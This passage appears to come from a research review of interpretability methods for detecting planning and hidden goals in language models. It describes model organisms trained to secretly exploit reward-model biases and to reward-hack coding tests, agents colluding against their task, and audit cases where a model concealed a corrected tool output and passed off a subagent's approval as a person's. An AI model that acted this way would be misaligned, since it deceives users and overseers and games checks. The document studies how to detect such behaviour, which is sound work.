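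The researchers tested this by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. They changed each position slightly, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered them by only 0.55.

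One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe modelled on this head identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

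Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela compares several lines of play. Their results were also weaker when the opponent's reply wasn't a capture on the square of the first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override what the network finds by looking ahead.

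### Telling a plan from a habit

A probe that predicts a model's future behaviour isn't enough to show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but the model isn't planning anything. The paper also describes a hypothetical model that already represents "Austin" when it has processed only "The capital of Texas". Removing this representation might stop the model from outputting "Austin" later. But the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital, so the model hasn't chosen it to lead up to "Austin".

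They require a planned outcome to influence what comes before it. Combined with the need to encode the outcome early, this gives three conditions for calling an internal state a plan:

1. It encodes an outcome before the outcome happens.
2. Changing it changes the outcome.
3. Changing it also changes the steps in between, so that they lead to the new outcome.

A habit can meet the first condition and sometimes the second, but not the third. Someone who walks to work out of habit takes a predictable series of turns, but the first turn doesn't depend on the last. If the office moves, someone who plans the route changes the first turn too.

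The Sokoban agent meets all three conditions, since editing its route made it take different steps to the same targets. The evidence for Leela, the chess network, is less complete. Patching disrupted information about a later move and made the right first move less likely, but it didn't substitute a different later move and show that the first move changed to suit it. Leela also receives each position as a separate input, so it looks ahead afresh every time and doesn't have to remember a plan.

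Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate its options is stricter than these three conditions. Most experiments on language models don't test it.

### Rhymes, where the plan is a word

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning in language models because the planned item is a word and its position is predictable. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that started this line of work, a 2025 examination of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed to fit the new ending, as the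 third condition requires. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight," and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that second line. Swapping the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This is one worked example, and Nanda's team could not replicate the lens's results on rhymes in an open model.

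Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer from one sound to another, they took the difference between the average activations for the two sounds, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Steering usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It could also change the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after steering towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

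Changing the activation at the last word of the first line is a lot like changing that word, so a model could produce the new rhyme without planning ahead, by attending to that position when it reaches the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the words in between lead to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then had the model complete the rest of the second line. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The topic could explain part of this, since a line about darkness is likely to end in "night" or "light" anyway.

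Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read a couplet's coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, though the estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48 to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, and only changing the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there.

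Hanna and Ameisen looked for specific planned words in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead. They found better evidence of planning in a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must output "a" or "an" before "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" when it was correct. Removing features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely in examples the models had got wrong.

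This result could arise without planning if the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planned word's features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned word must influence the article largely through later features that promote "a" or "an".

These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different things. Maar and colleagues call planning universal in models with at least one billion parameters, but they tested whether a rhyme sound influences the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a specific word that the model had chosen in advance. Small models seem to show the first effect, but the evidence that models choose a specific word in advance when writing poetry comes mainly from Claude.

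### Plans that no single word describes

Some tests of planning exclude, by definition, plans that have no matching word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning only if applying the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction ranks a future token near the top. A feature for "a long answer in four steps" would fail this test, however much it influenced the text.

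Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used probes to look for such plans. They recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt, let it answer, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
- whether an answer would be correct
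- whether the model's view of a statement would match the truth

One study tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with their base versions. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance, even on different datasets for the same tasks. If the models do plan the length of their answers, they can barely report it. When asked, they estimated it poorly, and the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length.

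Dong and colleagues call these results planning, but Hanna and Ameisen object that successful decoding meets only the first of the three conditions. A probe can also use information in the prompt. A request for a detailed essay usually gets a long answer, and a hard maths problem usually takes more steps than an easy one, so beating chance doesn't show that the model has planned anything. The fifth property is especially unlikely to be a plan, because a model doesn't normally plan to be wrong. A probe could predict mistakes by detecting difficult questions.

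Some evidence about length now comes from interventions. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains linear probes to estimate how many tokens remain in an answer. The estimate jumps up when the model writes "Wait" and starts to reconsider, so it doesn't merely count down from a number fixed at the start. Steering along the probe's direction changes the answer's length, which meets the second condition.

The third condition requires more than a change in length. The direction might track how much length remains and make the model stop when none is left. A model steered towards a short answer would then break off in the middle. If the model had a plan for the answer, it would leave out minor points and still reach a conclusion. Comparing the content of steered answers could distinguish these possibilities.

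*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes closer to meeting the third condition. Its probes, built from differences between averages, read a model's final answer from activations before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along a probe's direction changed the answer. Sometimes the model then invented false premises to support the new answer, as it would if it were working towards a conclusion it had already chosen. In other cases the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. Quite often the premises were false and the answer still didn't follow, which looks more like damage from steering than a plan. The paper also argues that the direction represents concepts that are relevant to the question and together determine the answer, rather than the answer itself.

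Some evidence suggests that models don't normally plan whole answers in detail. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, the probes predicted the token eight places ahead no more accurately than guessing from word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites earlier decoding experiments to support the view that models plan mainly for the near future. A model could still plan a rough outline, such as an answer's length and conclusion, without choosing the words. But these experiments don't reveal anything in a language model like the Sokoban agent's routes, which contain several future steps that researchers can read and edit one by one.

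### A hidden objective

A goal is harder to find than a plan because it isn't tied to one outcome. A model whose goal is to please its graders might add chocolate to a recipe in one conversation and recommend bottled water in another. To test whether auditors could discover such a goal, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model organism, a model with a deliberately implanted flaw. They taught it that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this.

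Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to this model at the start of its answers. The prompts included neutral questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. The tokens "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 for all three kinds of prompt, most often for those that touched on a bias, but never in a baseline model without the implanted objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the flawed model.

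This is a good result for the J-lens, because a multiplication question has nothing to do with rewards or biases. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list made up mostly of words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from those two words that the model is exploiting the biases, or that it is hiding this from the user.

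### A model that learned to cheat on code

The same paper examines a model organism made by MacDiarmid and colleagues. This model learned reward hacking, getting a high score through a loophole, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents describing particular hacks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. It learned to cheat on many of them and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary chats but not in longer coding tasks where it acted on its own.

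Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints (saved versions) of the model: a baseline with neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning, and versions saved after the documents, after the coding tasks, and after the safety training. They gave each one 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They forced each answer to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top ten at that token.

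The baseline showed almost none of these words. They appeared often in the other three checkpoints, even for a harmless request to write a function that validates credit card numbers. They were common after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Training on coding tasks made them more frequent, and safety training made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. Prompts unrelated to coding produced no such words in any checkpoint, which fits the model's tendency to misbehave mainly in code.

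### A goal or only a topic

When "reward" or "secretly" appears in a readout, the model may have a corresponding goal, or it may only associate the situation with that topic. Someone who has just read a book about burglary might think of burglars on seeing an open window, without wanting to climb in. Among Hanna and Ameisen's planning features, the one for "accountant" seems to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is planning to say it, so its activity alone doesn't establish that there is a plan.

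The second checkpoint of the reward-hacking model raises the same problem. It had been trained on documents about hacks but not yet rewarded for using them. The simplest explanation for "secretly" and "trick" at that stage is that the documents linked code with cheating. The later rise and fall of these words roughly followed the model's behaviour, which suggests that they reflect more than the topic. But reinforcement learning also gave the model many examples of its own cheating, which could strengthen the association too. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned both facts about biased reward models and a goal of exploiting them. A better baseline would be a model that had learned the same facts but not the goal.

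*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) includes a control that separates goal from topic more directly. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked in groups, and some received private instructions to work together against the group's official task. Just before they replied, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-lens readouts. When the researchers gave the same agents the same task with honest instructions, 33 of the 100 still had such words, so in these cases the task must have been enough to bring them up. Remorse words separated the two conditions best, appearing in the readouts of 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones.

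The rest of the difference may still not show a goal, because only the colluding agents had read instructions to collude. An agent that read them and decided to refuse might have the same words in its readout. It would help to test agents that refuse, or that receive the instructions and then a message cancelling them.

Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch, and answer with one letter. The J-lens mainly showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. The prompt named both strategies in either case, so its topic can't explain the difference. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the answer in both cases. J-lens words can therefore reflect what a model has chosen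 to do, at least for a simple choice that the prompt spells out.

A goal should also influence behaviour in many situations. For the model with the hidden objective, one could remove the directions for "reward" and "bias" and check whether it stops adding chocolate to recipes and recommending bottled water, while still answering other questions normally. If it still does these things, the two words may be a by-product of what the model learned.

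Knowing about a topic and having a disposition may not be entirely separate in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on reflections, in which it stated ethical principles after someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts during those tasks, and ablating their directions largely undid the improvement. The synthetic documents about cheating could likewise have changed the behaviour of the model trained on them, in which case "secretly" at the second checkpoint might be an early sign of the disposition itself.

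### Implanted flaws and natural ones

It is uncertain how well results from model organisms carry over to unintended flaws. Both models were trained partly on material that described the flaw, which probably makes words such as "bias" and "trick" easier to find because training connected them directly with the behaviour. A model that discovered a loophole through reinforcement learning alone might never have been trained on a description of it. Its representation of the loophole would then be less likely to line up with any token.

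The reward-hacking model is the more realistic of the two, since it was trained on real coding tasks and its wider misbehaviour was not directly trained. But the documents came first, so the experiment can't show what the lens would have found without them.

Cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provide a partial comparison, because nobody had implanted the behaviour. In the case of the invented bug, "panic" appeared in the readout before "fake" did, at the comma where the model changed course. In another case, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling the user, and "secret" appeared just after the wrong output. In a third, the model had a second agent under its control approve an action, then treated the approval as a person's, and the readout included "fake" and "fraud".

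These are the same kinds of words as in the reward-hacking model, so the lens can pick up some natural misbehaviour. But they appeared when Opus 4.6 was already doing something wrong or about to do it. In the two model organisms, the words appeared at the start of answers to ordinary requests, before the model had done anything suspicious. Auditors would most want this kind of early warning, but so far the evidence for it comes from models that researchers deliberately gave flaws.

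## Which methods find what in direct comparisons

To choose between methods, an auditor needs experiments that test them on the same task, rather than each on its own. Several studies from 2026 do this. In most of them, the auditor is a language model, and the researchers measure how much each method improves the auditor's answers.

### One investigator with three kinds of readout

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which an investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, judged 18 claims about what the model under study was thinking in six transcripts. The investigator could ask for a readout at any position. Depending on the condition, it received the J-lens's top 25 tokens, a description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), or labelled features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The investigator ran ten times per claim, and a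 language model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the evidence cited.

The J-lens investigator did about as well as the NLA investigator on four transcripts: the blackmail scenario, the couplet about the rabbit, a calculator that returned a wrong result, and a geometry problem in which the model kept deriving 24 but writing 48. It did slightly better than the SAE investigator on four claims and worse on one.

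The J-lens investigator fell behind on the other two transcripts. In one, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The J-lens investigator averaged 4.5 on this transcript and the NLA investigator 10.0. One claim concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered suggestive but inconclusive. A plausible cause is that the claim combines several ideas and no token expresses the combination.

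In the other transcript, the model answered an English message in Russian, and the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. The investigator had to judge whether the model took the user to be Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The investigator found no Russian-specific tokens that early and answered no. A missing word probably doesn't explain this, since "Russian" is common enough that it almost certainly has a token. The information may have been in a format the lens can't read, or at a layer other than 71, the only one the investigator saw. The NLA may also have been wrong.

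The last possibility is hard to dismiss because the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study. The test therefore partly measured whether the NLA investigator could repeat earlier NLA findings, so the investigator's near-perfect scores are weak evidence of accuracy.

Some of those findings have independent support. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. For the even-number prompt, they edited an NLA description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This supports the claim that the model was tracking the reward, which the J-lens also showed, but not the claim that it suspected a test, which the J-lens investigator failed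 to establish.

The comparison also didn't test an investigator without readouts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, examined four case studies from the NLA paper and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the four were among the transcripts where the J-lens and the NLA tied, so the ties may partly reflect what the investigator could work out without either tool.

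### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own benchmark includes auditors without NLAs. The target is a version of the model organism that secretly tries to please biased reward models. It is based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and learned about the biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Noticing only a habit, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, was not enough.

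Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, and the NLA's descriptions identified that habit as a known bias of reward models. SAE features represented individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of a reward model bias.

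This is the clearest case of a sentence readout finding a non-lexical concept that another method missed under the same conditions, but it has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had implicit knowledge of the Oxford documents even though its own training used general text that did not include them. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text about individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer would have missed the goal. The NLA also didn't help auditors find significantly more of the individual habits. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, they usually found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit.

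### Benchmarks where internal tools add little

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a wider range of flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to reveal its behaviour, either by having it imitate answers that revealed nothing or through a method that also penalised answers that did. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

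With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to 51.6–58.0% without reading activations. They used another language model to write many varied inputs, such as raw text for the flawed model to continue outside the chat format.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, while the logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

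Some failures were the investigator's fault. For the model that hard-coded test answers, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The benchmark therefore measures both what a readout contains and how well an investigator uses it. It predates NLAs and the J-lens, so it doesn't show how well they would have performed.

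Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

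None of the tools improved predictions on either of the two main target models. The readouts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

They attribute the better results on planted flaws to planted concepts looking out of place. Reward models have nothing to do with an omelette recipe, so an auditor notices when they appear in a readout. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so it stands out less. This is a serious reason for caution about results from model organisms. However, the study covers only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain, and a natural hidden goal might look as out of place as a planted one. The study also excluded steering, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment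 that Opus had to predict.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule tested one to four of ten input fields, for example whether logging was off and whether a risk score exceeded 70. A language model saw ten of the decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicted the rest.

When the Gemma models gave no explanations, accuracy was 75.0% with no tool, 74.6% with the logit lens and 74.9% with SAE features. Accuracy rose to 79.7% with relevance patching, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each input field contributed to a decision. When the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, accuracy from reading the explanations was 81.8%, higher than with any internal tool.

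The researchers examined what each tool's scores depended on. For the logit lens, the field itself accounted for 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used that field added only 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was processing, whereas relevance patching showed what affected its decision. An auditor who finds "reward" in a token list similarly has to work out whether reward is one of the model's goals or just a topic it is processing.

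Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (natural-log units), that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond the transcript and any explanation the model gives. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If a readout only restates the transcript, I is 0 and a perfect reader gains nothing. An imperfect reader might still benefit from having a detail in the transcript pointed out, so a benchmark with a weak investigator can make a tool look more informative than it is.

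### Evidence for each kind of concept

These comparisons barely cover instructions for computations, low-level bookkeeping or concepts that people lack, so the evidence on these comes from experiments with single methods. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens showed "doubled", and swapping its direction for that of "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, but no corresponding word appeared for adding 7. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may partly treat adding 7 as a single operation too, but that the lens can't show it because no token means "add seven".

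They also applied the J-lens to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate a feed-forward block. Three features each responded to a concept, such as water, together with signs of French, and promoted the start of the French word for that concept. These are selected examples, but they show that a dictionary method can identify a step in a computation.

Names that span several tokens have received more attention. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) works around the single-token limit by using a number's first non-zero token to represent the whole number, but phrase readouts such as the template lens are a better solution.

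| Kind of concept | Lenses | Phrases and sentences | Probes | SAEs | Steering and other interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of several tokens | Mostly failure: fragments such as "black" | Success: "blackmail" | Success: "hot dog" classified as food | Success: a feature for living rooms | Success: swapping two composers |
| Idea spread over many tokens, such as being tested | Success when researchers choose the words | Success, with some missed cases | Both: good on familiar data, often poor on new data | Both: found fabricated content, did poorly on harmful intent | Success: ablation led to some blackmail |
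| Instruction for a computation | Both: "doubled" but nothing for "add seven" | None | None | Success: translation features in transcoders | Success: function vectors |
| Low-level bookkeeping | Failure: unrelated tokens for a loop variable | None | Success: verb tense | Success: a feature for the loop variable | Both: changed answer length but not line breaks |
| Concept people lack | None | None | Tentative success: chess concepts in AlphaZero | None | None |

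"Success" means at least one experiment worked, and "none" means there is no clear published test. The entries come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Researchers also knew most of these concepts before they looked for them, so the table is better evidence that a method can detect a kind of concept than that it would help an auditor find an unexpected one.

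### An order of work

Nobody has tested a full sequence of methods, but these results suggest starting with experiments that need few resources and leaving those that need more until there is a specific idea to check.

1. Edit the prompt and sample new answers. One of Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2. If the only question is what triggers a behaviour, this may answer it.
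2. Read the J-lens across the middle layers at the start of the model's turn, at punctuation, and where its behaviour changes. Building a lens can take only about an hour even for a very large model, and reading it adds little to the cost of running the model. If a clear word appears, go straight to step 5. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, J-lens directions can also steer the model, which is largely not true of the logit and tuned lenses.
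3. If the list contains fragments, scattered words or nothing recognisable, get phrases or sentences at selected positions. NLAs take much more compute to train and run than a lens does, so much depends on whether one already exists. If the model has an SAE, look for features that are unusually active in the suspicious transcript.
4. Write matched examples with and without the suspected concept, train a probe, and test it on a different format and against random directions. The computation is cheap, and most of the work goes into the examples.
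5. Ablate or swap the concept's direction. The blackmail experiment required 360 runs of the scenario, and a control for general damage would have added another 180. For a concept with no token, an edited NLA description can supply a direction, although this worked only about half the time when researchers used it to change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet.

Auditors can stop with a positive finding when the concept predicts behaviour in new transcripts better than the transcripts alone do, and removing its direction changes that behaviour more than an equally large control change does. If only the first is true, they have found a useful indicator but haven't shown that the model uses it.

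If no idea survives these tests, auditors should stop when they have used up a budget they set in advance, and report that they did not find a concept. This result is more reassuring the more often the procedure finds concepts that are there. Suppose auditors think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their procedure detects such goals 15% of the time with no false alarms. Finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 46% (0.425 / 0.925).

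### What a fair test would need

To measure that detection rate for non-lexical concepts, researchers would have to plant a concept that has no token and show that the model uses it. For example, they could train a model to answer cautiously whenever a message contains more dates than names. The training data should contain only examples, because documents describing the rule would supply words that a lens could detect.

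Changing one date into a name should then reverse the behaviour in borderline cases. This wouldn't prove that the model represents the comparison, because each date might make the model more cautious and each name less cautious, with no internal state that stands for "more dates than names". Researchers could make several unrelated behaviours depend on the comparison, to encourage the model to compute it once. Swapping activations between closely matched messages should then change all of those behaviours together.

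Each method should get the same budget and an investigator who doesn't know the rule the model learned. The test would also need an investigator who sees only the transcripts, and a control model trained on the same messages but with a different rule. An investigator's description should count as correct if it predicts the model's behaviour on new messages, whatever words it uses. Researchers should repeat the training in several ways, because Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a tool's success depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw it is meant to find.

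None of the studies meets all these conditions. Zhong and colleagues come closest, since their rules have no single-token names and demonstrably determine the models' decisions. But they did not test probes, NLAs or the J-lens, and they don't claim that the models internally represent the rules as written. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The correct answer is exact, but it is a word, so the test is too easy to show whether a method can find concepts that have no word.

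Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, trained a small transformer on text from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. The network has to track those states to predict the next token well, although no token names them. Ostrow theorises that the J-lens favours directions whose effect on later layers is strong and consistent across contexts. When Ostrow changed the process so that these effects became more or less consistent, the lens's response changed as predicted. The same setup could test probes, SAEs and verbalisers on states that are known exactly, though a network this small might represent them more simply than a large language model represents a goal.
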